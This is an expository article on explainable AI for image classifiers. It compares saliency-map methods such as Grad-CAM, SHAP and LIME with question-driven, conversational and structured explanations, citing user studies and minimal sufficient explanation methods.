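# Question-answering and structured explanations as alternatives to saliency maps

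## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "train" or "horse", usually with a score for every possible label. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through many layers of small numerical filters. The filters' settings come from training on labelled pictures, and reading them gives almost no idea why a particular photograph was labelled "train". Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such outputs. One of its most popular tools is the saliency map, or heatmap, a picture that colours each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. Saliency maps are the image form of feature attribution, which is any method that gives each input feature a number for its share in one output.

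Researchers have built two alternatives to saliency maps. A conversational explanation consists of answers to a user's questions about the model, including follow-up questions. A structured explanation states how parts combine. It can be a rule, a graph, a set of parts that suffice for the output, or a relation between named concepts. Knowing what a saliency map can and cannot express makes both alternatives easier to understand.

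*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) includes a picture that a network correctly labelled "train", with a saliency map that highlights the rails below the train. Another picture contains no train but got the same label, and its map highlights something resembling a rail. A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it covers one output, here the label on one photograph. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as whether rails generally make the network more likely to label a photograph "train". A counterfactual is a changed input for which the model would give a different output. The train photograph with its rails painted over would be a counterfactual if the network no longer labelled it "train".

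Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. If a network identifies trains by responding to rails, a map that highlighted the locomotive would convince most people but would be wrong about the network. Over-reliance means following the model's advice when it is wrong. For example, a user might accept the label "train" for a photograph with no train in it because the coloured lines on the map look like a reason.

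### How a map is computed

The simplest recipe uses the gradient of the class score. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score that the network gives to class $c$ on image $I$. If this score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would already be the explanation. A deep network's score is far more tangled than that, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate it by a weighted sum close to one particular image $I_0$:

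$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ holds one number for each pixel in each colour channel. The saliency map assigns each pixel the largest absolute value across its channels, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to calculate how each parameter affects the loss.

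A large value in a gradient-based saliency map means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. It doesn't show what would happen if the pixel were absent. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for a part of the image that matters a great deal.

The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on image labels alone, with no boxes marking the objects, and then used its maps to draw boxes in the 2013 localisation challenge on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their error was 46.4%, counting an image as a success if any of five guesses was right. The winner, which was trained with boxes, had an error of 29.9%.

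Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient at a later point in the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each recording where in the picture one filter responds. Call the $k$-th grid $A^k$ and the class score $y^c$. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the score over each grid of $Z$ cells, which gives the grid a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

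$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the regions that raise the score for class $c$. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time, and software stretches it over the photograph as a soft blob of colour. Its advantage is that it separates classes. On a picture with a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog, whereas earlier pixel-level methods such as Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, and it produces crisp outlines.

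Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $F$ be the set of image parts and $f(S)$ the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are visible. The value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference that part $i$ makes when it joins the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The formula is therefore the same as revealing the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each part adds. The number of subsets doubles with each extra part, so software has to sample them for real images.

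Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They also proved that, among explanations that add up one number per part, it is the only one with three properties. The numbers sum to the model's output ("local accuracy"). A part missing from the input gets zero. If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's number does not fall.

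LIME, a slightly older method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also gives each part of the image one number. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily. In 2016 this took about ten minutes per image on a large network.

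### Two models with the same map

A saliency map leaves information out because it gives each part of the image only one number. For example, two models might each output yes or no for an image with three patches, A, B and C. Model 1 outputs yes if C is visible, or if both A and B are. Model 2 outputs yes if C is visible along with at least one of A and B. Both models output yes on the full image and no on a blank one. The patches can be revealed in six orders. In each order, exactly one patch changes the output from no to yes, and that patch gets all the credit for that order.

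| Order of appearance | Patch that turns Model 1 to yes | Patch that turns Model 2 to yes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | C |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | C |
| B, C, A | C | C |
| C, A, B | C | A |
| C, B, A | C | B |

In each column, A gets the credit once, B once and C four times. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for both models, and the two saliency maps are identical, with C in strong colour and A and B faint.

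If C is covered, Model 1 still outputs yes because A and B are both visible, but Model 2 outputs no. Both models have the same saliency map, so a user cannot tell from it whether the decision depends on C. Adding the values for the remaining patches gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 for both models, while the true outputs are 1 and 0, because local accuracy guarantees the sum only for the unaltered image.

The match arises because Model 2 is Model 1 with every "and" changed to "or" and every "or" to "and", so the patch that decides an ordering in one model decides the reversed ordering in the other. Making the same swap in any yes/no rule built from "and" and "or" alone produces the same kind of match. A LIME-style fit also gives both models the same weights, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, when all eight ways of covering the patches are weighted equally.

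Some saliency maps would distinguish these two models. Covering one patch at a time never changes Model 1's output, and it changes Model 2's only when the covered patch is C. But the resulting map of Model 1 is blank, even though the image contains two separate sets of patches that are each enough for a yes. The user still lacks the model's rule, which a list of the smallest sets of patches sufficient for a yes would supply.

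Saliency maps also leave out properties of the image as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the label, so no patch-based explanation can describe it. Alqaraawi and colleagues make the same point about contrast and lighting, which have no specific location to colour. They add that maps are poor at showing the effect of missing evidence. When a network misses a horse, the map for "horse" usually highlights very little, so the user learns that there was not much evidence but not what the network would have needed.

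### Whether the map depends on the model at all

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether saliency maps reflect the model, and proposed two tests that a faithful map should pass easily. The parameter test replaces the network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels, and compares its maps with those of the properly trained network. A map that hardly changes when the model has lost everything it learned cannot help anyone debug that model.

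The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper hybrid of the two methods that Selvaraju and colleagues had used in their own user tests. The maps from both failed methods stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output closely resembled those maps. The results were less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the input. The signs of the values scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the shape of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Most people would take a convincing outline of a bird for a good explanation, so judging maps by eye favors plausible maps and reveals very little about whether they are faithful to the model.

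The randomisation test is still used, but its verdicts on particular methods have been challenged. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, reports that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps of the properly trained network covered the relevant object (an espresso, in one example), while the maps of a random network spread over the others too. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Plausibly, when a picture contains a single object, any method that traces edges will trace that object whatever the network has learned, so the test has little to detect. The reply also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, which limits every test of this kind. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explainable AI in computer vision, still lists the randomisation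 test among the measures for saliency maps. It is worth running before anyone relies on a map, preferably on images where the method could fail. Passing rules out one kind of failure but does not solve the problem of the two models above.

### What people can do with a map

A saliency map takes seconds to read and can reveal a gross error that an accuracy figure does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and participants trusted it less after seeing explanations. This result favours maps, but the case was easy, with two classes and one glaring flaw.

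*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 online workers looked at images with their saliency maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the model. The experimenters knew roughly what the right answer was because they had controlled the training data. Workers chose the right concept 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

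Alqaraawi and colleagues tested simulatability, meaning how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's output on new inputs. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For every image, they could study 12 similar examples with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example, and half saw the network's scores, so some saw both and some saw neither. Nobody saw a map of the image they had to predict, so this was a fair test of whether anything learned from the maps carried over to new images.

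Saliency maps helped participants slightly in predicting whether the network would succeed. Those with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without 55.1% (p = 0.045). Showing scores made no significant difference, and maps did not change participants' confidence. Across all groups, participants did well on images the network got right (79.4%) but worse than chance on its false alarms (46.9%) and misses (36.7%). They expected the network to succeed in 67.3% of cases, but it succeeded in 42.9%. The experimenters chose a set of images with unusually many errors and did not fully balance their order, so the breakdown by type of error is suggestive at best. Still, users mostly need an explanation when the model is about to be wrong, and in those cases participants predicted poorly with or without maps.

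The maps' clearest effect was on what participants paid attention to. When participants were asked which features the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the answers from those with maps named things a map can highlight, such as legs, tail and outline, compared with 54.6% from those without maps. This is a benefit if the network does respond to legs. But participants with maps also mentioned background and colour less often, and those may matter just as much.

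People more often have to decide whether to accept a network's label than predict what the network will output. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay users on this decision. Each user saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Some users saw only these, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small region that best preserves the score), or the three most similar training images with the same label. A further group saw a map from a salient-object detector, a program that finds the main object in a photograph and has no connection to the classifier. One third of the images were correctly labelled, one third were mislabelled, and one third had tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier. The table gives the average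 percentage of correct decisions on everyday ImageNet pictures and on pictures of 120 dog breeds.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet the differences among the three maps were not statistically significant. A map with no information about the classifier helped people about as much as two maps computed from it, which counts somewhat against the view that users benefit from insight into the model. The nearest training images did better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object map. One example of why is a photograph of a bee eater that the classifier had labelled as a lorikeet. The map only coloured the bird, but the three lorikeets from the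 training set had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see the mistake.

Maps do better when the images have the original dataset's mix of easy and hard cases and none are doctored. On such ImageNet images, the classifier alone, accepting every label above a fixed confidence, made the right decision 80.79% of the time. People shown the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people also shown a map reached up to 88.77%. On dog images, though, people with scores, or with scores and maps, did worse than the classifier alone (76.45% against 81.14%), and only those with nearest images did better, at 82.88%. Most lay users cannot tell one mountain dog from another, and highlighting part of the dog's body does not teach them how. But on doctored dog pictures, nearest images tended to make users agree with wrong labels. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning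 researchers, accuracy was 76.67% with nearest images and 68.00% with Grad-CAM.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of behavioural studies, also found that other types of explanation usually beat saliency maps, with exceptions that depended heavily on context. Maps designed for a specific application did better than standard ones, so some of the poor results may reflect the use of generic maps for tasks they didn't suit.

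Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found that the best choice of map depends on who is judging. They randomly assigned 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, to see maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw three photographs of one class with their maps, estimated how accurate the classifier was on that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly. Afterwards, participants rated their trust and satisfaction, and the researchers scored the maps on seven mathematical measures.

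Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Grad-CAM users did best on the tasks, misjudging the classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures. Kares and colleagues suggest, with some hesitation, that it may therefore suit audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most. That advice is hard to reconcile with the sanity checks, which Guided Backpropagation failed outright in their original form. An auditor would first want to see it pass those checks on the images at hand.

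Grad-CAM's lead may partly reflect how the maps were displayed. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation's didn't show it at all. Error rates in predicting individual labels ranged from 37% to 40%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The study had no group without maps, so its results don't show whether any of the three methods helped these participants more than the photographs alone would have.

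## Finding out which questions users have

The user studies of saliency maps gave people different tasks, from predicting a network's output to judging its labels. Each task raises a different question about the model, but a heatmap shows only which parts of the image mattered to the output. A designer can instead find out what users want to know first, and then look for a method that provides it.

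### Explanations as answers

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, describe earlier work by Lim and Dey on context-aware applications, which react to circumstances such as the user's location. Lim and Dey gave people scenarios and collected the questions they asked. People wanted to know why the application had done something, why it had not done something else, what it would do under other conditions, how certain it was and how they could control it.

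Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other, and concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. They are contrastive because someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than some expected alternative Q, which Miller calls the foil. For example, a birdwatcher who asks why an app labelled a photograph "House Wren" may have been expecting "Marsh Wren". Marsh Wrens have a white eyebrow stripe and House Wrens don't, so mentioning the stripe could fully answer the question. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same literature, repeats the philosopher Lipton's argument that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases. However,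 people often don't state the foil, which makes these questions harder for software to answer.

Explanations are selected, meaning that people expect one or two causes and would be baffled by a complete list. They are also social, because the explainer fits them to what the other person seems to believe already, usually in conversation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives this last point as a reason to make explanations interactive. But Miller's evidence is about people explaining things to people, so designers have to ask users whether they want the same from a classifier.

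### The XAI Question Bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller built a list of such questions, the XAI Question Bank ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). They first sorted existing explanation techniques by the form in which a user would see them, such as rules, ranked features or similar examples, and worked out which questions each form could answer. They took the categories "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" from Lim and Dey's list, and drew two more from the techniques. "How to be that" questions are about what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and "how to still be this" questions are about how much could change without altering the output. They also added categories for questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, which brought the total to nine.

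The researchers then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who worked on 16 AI products between them, mostly for analysis and decision support. Each interviewee first listed the questions that users of their product ask, then went through cards showing the bank's categories. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because they made sense only for a particular product, and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question.

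"Why" questions came up for every product, usually after the system did something unexpected. Only three questions in the whole collection were counterfactual ("what if" and the two "how to" types). Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Many designers hesitated to show accuracy figures, partly because lay users may not know how to read them and partly because accuracy on test data may not match what users experience.

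"Why not" questions frustrated the designers most. Techniques that highlight influential features explain only the output the model gave, without addressing the one the user expected. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, complained that LIME could name an item's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell but didn't show whether a skinny cut would do better. Running the model again with "skinny" in place of "boot" would answer that with almost no effort, so in this case the problem lay as much in the interface as in the method.

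Users also asked questions that the methods did not cover at all. They asked how the system would change over time and how they could change it themselves. They wanted to know what technical terms meant, why the model used a certain feature in the first place, and how other people had fared with the system.

The table below lists the nine categories, with an example of each for a bird-identification app, and methods that can answer them.

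| Question type | Example | Methods that can answer it | Does a heatmap answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the app say House Wren? | Feature attribution; a rule that the photo satisfies; similar training photos; named concepts | Yes, as far as location goes |
| Why not | Why didn't it say Marsh Wren? | Contrastive explanation, which gives the features that separate the two outputs | In part, by comparing the maps for both labels |
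| What if | What if I crop out the reeds? | Running the model on the changed input; a plot of the output against one feature | No |
| How to change it ("how to be that") | What would make the app say Marsh Wren? | Counterfactual | No |
| How to keep it ("how to still be this") | How much of the bird could be hidden without changing the label? | A rule that guarantees the output; a minimal sufficient explanation, meaning a smallest set of parts that alone keeps the model's confidence above a set threshold | No |
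| How in general | How does the app tell wrens apart? | Ranked features, rules or a decision tree that approximate the whole model | No |
| How well | How often does it confuse the two wrens? | Error rates for each kind of case; a confidence score for each output | No |
| On what data | Were there Marsh Wrens in the training photos? | A data sheet giving sources, size and known gaps | No |
| What the output covers | Which species can it name? | Documentation of the system's scope | No |

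According to Liao, Gruen and Miller, saliency methods answer only "why" questions. The methods get partial credit for "why not" in the table because some, such as Grad-CAM, can draw a separate map for each label. But if two maps both cover the bird's head, the user can't tell from them what the network found there or failed to find. The questions in the last three rows require only measurement and honest documentation, not an explanation algorithm.

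### From questions to a design

In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a four-step procedure. They tried it with a team building a system for a large hospital. The system used a patient's medical history and social circumstances to predict the risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay.

Designers first agree with users on what the AI should do, then ask them which questions it would have to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. For each question, they also ask why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like. In the hospital project, nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The person who asked twelve had a lot of experience with AI systems. Her questions included why a patient had this risk, whether she could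 adjust the patient's care, what had worked for patients with the same profile, why the developers had chosen this model, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had.

In the second step, the team sorts the questions into categories and ranks them, for example by frequency. All nine clinicians asked "why", six asked how to reduce a patient's risk ("how to be that"), five asked about the training data and four about performance. The IBM designers, by contrast, had reported only three counterfactual questions across all their products, so a ranking from one product seems to be a poor guide to the next.

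The team also sorts users' reasons for asking separately from the questions themselves, because two people can ask the same question for different purposes. A clinician who asks "why" might want to learn something new about the patient, choose the next treatment step, decide whether the patient needs more of her time, or judge whether to believe the prediction. The team treats these purposes as requirements and later checks its design against them.

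In the third step, designers and engineers choose a technique for each priority category, using a guide similar to the table above. To answer "why," the hospital team ranked the patient's features by their effect on the prediction. For "how to be that," it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, which finds the features whose change would alter the prediction most. A pop-up panel described the training data, including what was missing from it.

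The clinicians' questions about performance included which patients the model might work worse for. The engineers doubted that general statements about this would be reliable, so they compromised by displaying the model's uncertainty beside each prediction. This can warn a clinician not to rely on a particular prediction, but it doesn't answer her question, because a model can report low uncertainty and still be wrong about a whole group of patients.

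The fourth step is to build a prototype, check it against the requirements and revise it. The first version of the "how to be that" panel listed features that would lower a patient's predicted risk if they changed, including a mood disorder and past visits to the emergency department. Clinicians can't change past visits, and one participant had already said in the interviews that suggestions needed to be plausible and affordable: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers therefore excluded features that nobody can change from the algorithm's suggestions, and the team linked the remaining ones to actions a clinician could take. For example, they paired pneumonia risk with information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and smoking with programmes for quitting.

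The revision made the panel more useful but also easier to read too much into. The algorithm finds changes that lower the predicted risk, but a lower prediction doesn't prove that the patient is safer. The doctor's question about what had worked for similar patients has the same problem. Liao and colleagues classed it as a "how to be that" question, but it is about the results of real treatments, and a counterfactual computed from the model contains no information about those. They kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so the case shows how the process works but not whether the clinicians made better decisions.

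Liao and colleagues suggest that teams that cannot reach many users use the question bank as a checklist. Users tick the questions that apply to them or, if that isn't possible, the team guesses for them. Both methods depend on the bank covering what users want to know.

### What end users had to add

The bank's questions came from researchers and designers, who had reported their users' needs second-hand. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) compared the bank with what people said while using a system. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes using an image search tool for museum collections, working on their own research and thinking aloud. Nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then tried to match the historians' comments to the bank's 49 questions.

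They added 11 questions. Several were about search results: which museum a picture came from, what periods the collection covered, how many images the tool could recommend, and why it showed certain pictures before the user had done anything. Others were about how a setting that the user can adjust affects the results, who is responsible for the system, and whether it learns from the user's behaviour. Sipos and colleagues created a new category for two questions about the interface, such as what a particular button does.

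People can disagree about whether a question about a button calls for an explanation of the AI. Sipos and colleagues argue that a need counts even if nobody knows how to meet it. Either way, designers have to deal with such questions, because a user who doesn't understand the controls will get little out of a contrastive explanation. A label or a help page would answer many of them with less effort than an algorithm.

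The researchers also had trouble applying the bank. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?". Phrases such as "top rules" were unclear to them, and "parameters" could mean the developers' settings or the user's. Three researchers needed long discussions to tell the questions apart, so a lay user with a checklist is unlikely to do better. Sipos and colleagues wrote a definition and examples for every question but had not yet tested them on anyone else. They recommend that each team agree on what the questions mean for its own product.

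### What users say they want

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and their knowledge of AI varied just as widely. In a survey based on the question bank, they said they were curious about practically everything, but half said they wouldn't go far out of their way to find out. One preferred not to know, saying, "I don't want to ruin the mystique." A checklist will therefore tend to collect many ticks without showing which questions matter most to users. Asking what they would do with the answer, as the hospital team did, is a better way to identify those questions.

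When the conversation turned to using the app, all 20 wanted something practical. Eight asked for a display of the app's confidence. Others wanted to know which stretch of a recording contained which bird, or what kinds of input the app handles badly. Some had already tested the app by playing it the sounds of other animals or removing the location from a photograph. A confidence score can help users decide whether to believe an identification, even though it is a poor answer to "why a House Wren?". The demand for scores is therefore compatible with another of Miller's findings, that probabilities explain less effectively than causes.

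Kim and colleagues then showed participants three real identifications, two of them wrong, with mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. The first was a heatmap, and the second showed similar training photos. The third listed concepts such as "long beak" with a number for each. The fourth, called a prototype explanation, drew boxes around parts of the user's photo and matched each to a part of a training photo.

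Fourteen participants picked the prototypes as a favourite. They said the prototypes matched how birders think and teach, and they liked seeing the evidence marked on their own picture. Participants also liked the concept lists, except for the numbers ("Like is 1.7 good?") and the vague vocabulary, since birders speak of wingbars and rumps rather than white bodies. Opinions of the heatmap were the most mixed. Some found it intuitive, and a few used it to work out how the app had gone wrong, but ten called it too coarse or uninformative, and a common remark was that it just highlighted the bird.

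The researchers had designed these mock-ups without access to Merlin's model. The reactions show which forms of explanation people like, but not whether the explanations are faithful to the model, and a heatmap with finer detail might have done better. Participants' reasons for wanting explanations may be the more lasting finding. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, twice as many as wanted to judge when to trust the app. Four hoped to learn how to take photographs that the app could identify more easily.

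In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers who work with models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used feature-attribution methods such as LIME or SHAP. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 24 suggested an interactive dialogue before the interviewer mentioned it. They wanted to ask questions in ordinary language without writing code, and 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

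Of the 26 participants, 24 also complained that explanations come with no indication of how accurate they are. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method, so most couldn't check an explanation themselves. A dialogue doesn't solve this problem and could hide it, because a fluent answer is worded just as confidently whether or not the method behind it worked. Lakkaraju and colleagues had only a proposed design for such a system, so the participants were giving their opinion of an idea. Other developers soon began building on the same idea, and Sipos and colleagues note that one group based a conversational agent on the question bank.

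The two groups probably need different interfaces. A doctor who examines model outputs for her research has reasons to keep asking questions. Someone on a walk who wouldn't go out of their way for an answer is unlikely to type several questions into a chat window, so the app should show the most important answer without being asked.

### One photograph, from question to method

One photograph in Kim and colleagues' interviews shows a Marsh Wren that Merlin had misidentified as a House Wren, a mistake experienced birders also make. Suppose the user is still at the marsh and can see the bird.

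She will probably ask first whether the app is right. This question belongs under "how well", and a confidence score partly answers it. The app could also show the second most likely species and how often it mistakes one for the other on test photographs, so that she knows what to be careful about.

If the second candidate is a Marsh Wren, her next question will be why the app didn't choose it. Tapping on that candidate identifies the foil she has left unspoken. A list of concepts or matched parts for both species could then show that an eyebrow stripe counts towards Marsh Wren and that the model didn't detect one. She can look at the bird to check whether it has the stripe. A heatmap would colour the bird's head without showing which feature mattered.

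She may also ask what kind of photograph would get a better answer, which is a "how to be that" question. An unrestricted counterfactual might add a white stripe to the bird. The hospital team's remedy of allowing only changes that the user can make works here too. The app can test a tighter crop or a brighter exposure by running the model again. It can't test a different view of the bird from the same photograph, but if its test results show fewer errors on side views, it can advise her to wait for one.

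Kim and colleagues propose a design for Merlin that combines the forms of explanation their participants liked. Boxes on the user's photograph open to show the matching part of a training photo and a short description, and the numbers stay hidden unless the user wants them. This design works well for "why" questions. For "why not" questions, it would also need to show the same parts for the second candidate. The heatmap could stay as an optional check on whether the model responded to the reeds instead of the bird, because that question is about location, which a heatmap can show. A developer at the company would start from other questions, probably about the training data and the model's general logic, and would therefore choose different methods.

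### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

None of these interview studies measured whether explanations improved anyone's decisions, and there are good reasons not to assume they did. Merlin's users found similar training photos easy to understand but uninformative. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, such photos both helped and did harm, and the users' opinion predicts neither effect. In the study by Kares and colleagues, ratings of trust and satisfaction didn't predict performance either.

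An explanation that people want can even do harm. Two of the Merlin users pointed out that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification could make a learner hold on to the mistake, and that if the app relies on users to confirm sightings, the error could get back into the data.

Users also cannot ask about problems they have never imagined. One Merlin user said that questions about why the app gave a particular answer, or what would change it, would never have occurred to them. Someone who doesn't know that a network can recognise trains by the rails has no reason to ask what happens when the rails are covered. The people who built or tested the model have to add that question to the list.

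## Explaining a decision by sufficient parts and rules

To know what a network would output with the rails covered, a user has to know which parts of the photograph are enough for the label "train". A minimal sufficient explanation is such a set of parts, with none to spare. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, require the set to keep at least 90% of the model's confidence on the full image. Write $f_c(x)$ for the model's confidence in label $c$ on the full image $x$, and $f_c(N)$ for its confidence when only the parts in $N$ are visible. Then $N$ is a minimal sufficient explanation if

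$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_c(N') < 0.9\, f_c(x) \ \text{ for every smaller set } N' \subset N$$

If a network is 80% confident that a photograph shows a goldfinch, a set of parts is sufficient only if the network stays at least 72% confident when it sees those parts alone. A minimal set has no superfluous parts, but it isn't always the smallest, because the same image can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

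### What the sets restore

Minimal sufficient sets distinguish the two three-patch models, even though their Shapley values, and therefore their saliency maps, are the same. Model 1 outputs yes if C is present or if A and B are both present. Model 2 outputs yes if C is present along with A or B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {C} and {A, B} | {A, C} and {B, C} |
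| Output with C covered | Yes, because {A, B} is still complete | No, because both sets have lost a patch |
| Smallest coverings that give a no | A and C, or B and C | C, or A and B |

A patch that belongs to every sufficient set, like C in Model 2, is necessary for the decision. Model 1 has no such patch, so covering its patches one at a time produced a blank map. The coverings in the last row are the other model's sufficient sets, which also results from the swap between "and" and "or".

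If revealing more of the image never turns a yes into a no, the full list of minimal sets is the model's rule for that image. The output is yes whenever the visible patches include every patch in at least one set. A person can write this list by hand for three patches, but finding it for a photograph requires a search.

### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues searched photographs from ImageNet, using the convolutional network VGGNet as the model. There are too many sets of pixels to try them all, so they divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. The 49 patches still form about 563 trillion possible sets, so they used a beam search, which builds sets patch by patch and keeps only the most promising few at each step. The result is a structured attention graph, which software builds as follows.

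1. Compute an ordinary saliency map and average it over each patch. Take the highest-rated patches as starting sets of one patch each (three of them in the narrowest search, 15 in the widest).
2. Extend each set by one patch, trying the 15 highest-rated patches that it doesn't yet contain. Run the network on every extended set with all other patches blacked out, and keep the three (or 15) sets with the highest confidence.
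3. Repeat until the sets reach 90% of the confidence on the full image.
4. Choose three of the resulting sets that overlap as little as possible. These are the roots of the graph.
5. Remove one patch at a time from each root and run the network on what remains. Each result becomes a new node below the root. Continue in the same way from every node whose confidence is at least 40%.

Each node shows a partly hidden copy of the photograph and the network's confidence in the original label. Each arrow leads from a node to the same picture with one more patch hidden, and a red outline marks that patch. A large drop in confidence along an arrow means the newly hidden patch mattered in combination with the patches still visible. For Model 2, the roots {A, C} and {B, C} would both lead to a node with only C visible and a confidence of zero, so a reader would see that C alone is not enough.

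VGGNet labelled one photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". In the graph for this image, one node contains a coastal fence and its reflection, which together give a confidence above 83%. Without the reflection, confidence drops to 52%, and the reflection alone isn't enough for the label. So the network classified the fence as a cart, and the reflection raised its confidence. A heatmap could colour both regions, but it couldn't show that the fence supports the label to some extent on its own while the reflection only adds support.

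About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of at most ten patches, or roughly a fifth of the picture. The highest-rated patches from Grad-CAM and I-GOS maps reached the threshold at that size for only about 50% of images. I-GOS, a method from the same laboratory, searches for the mask that lowers the network's score most. The beam search has an advantage in this comparison because it tests each set on the network, while a map provides a single ranking. Still, the comparison shows that the patches with the highest individual ratings are often not the best combination.

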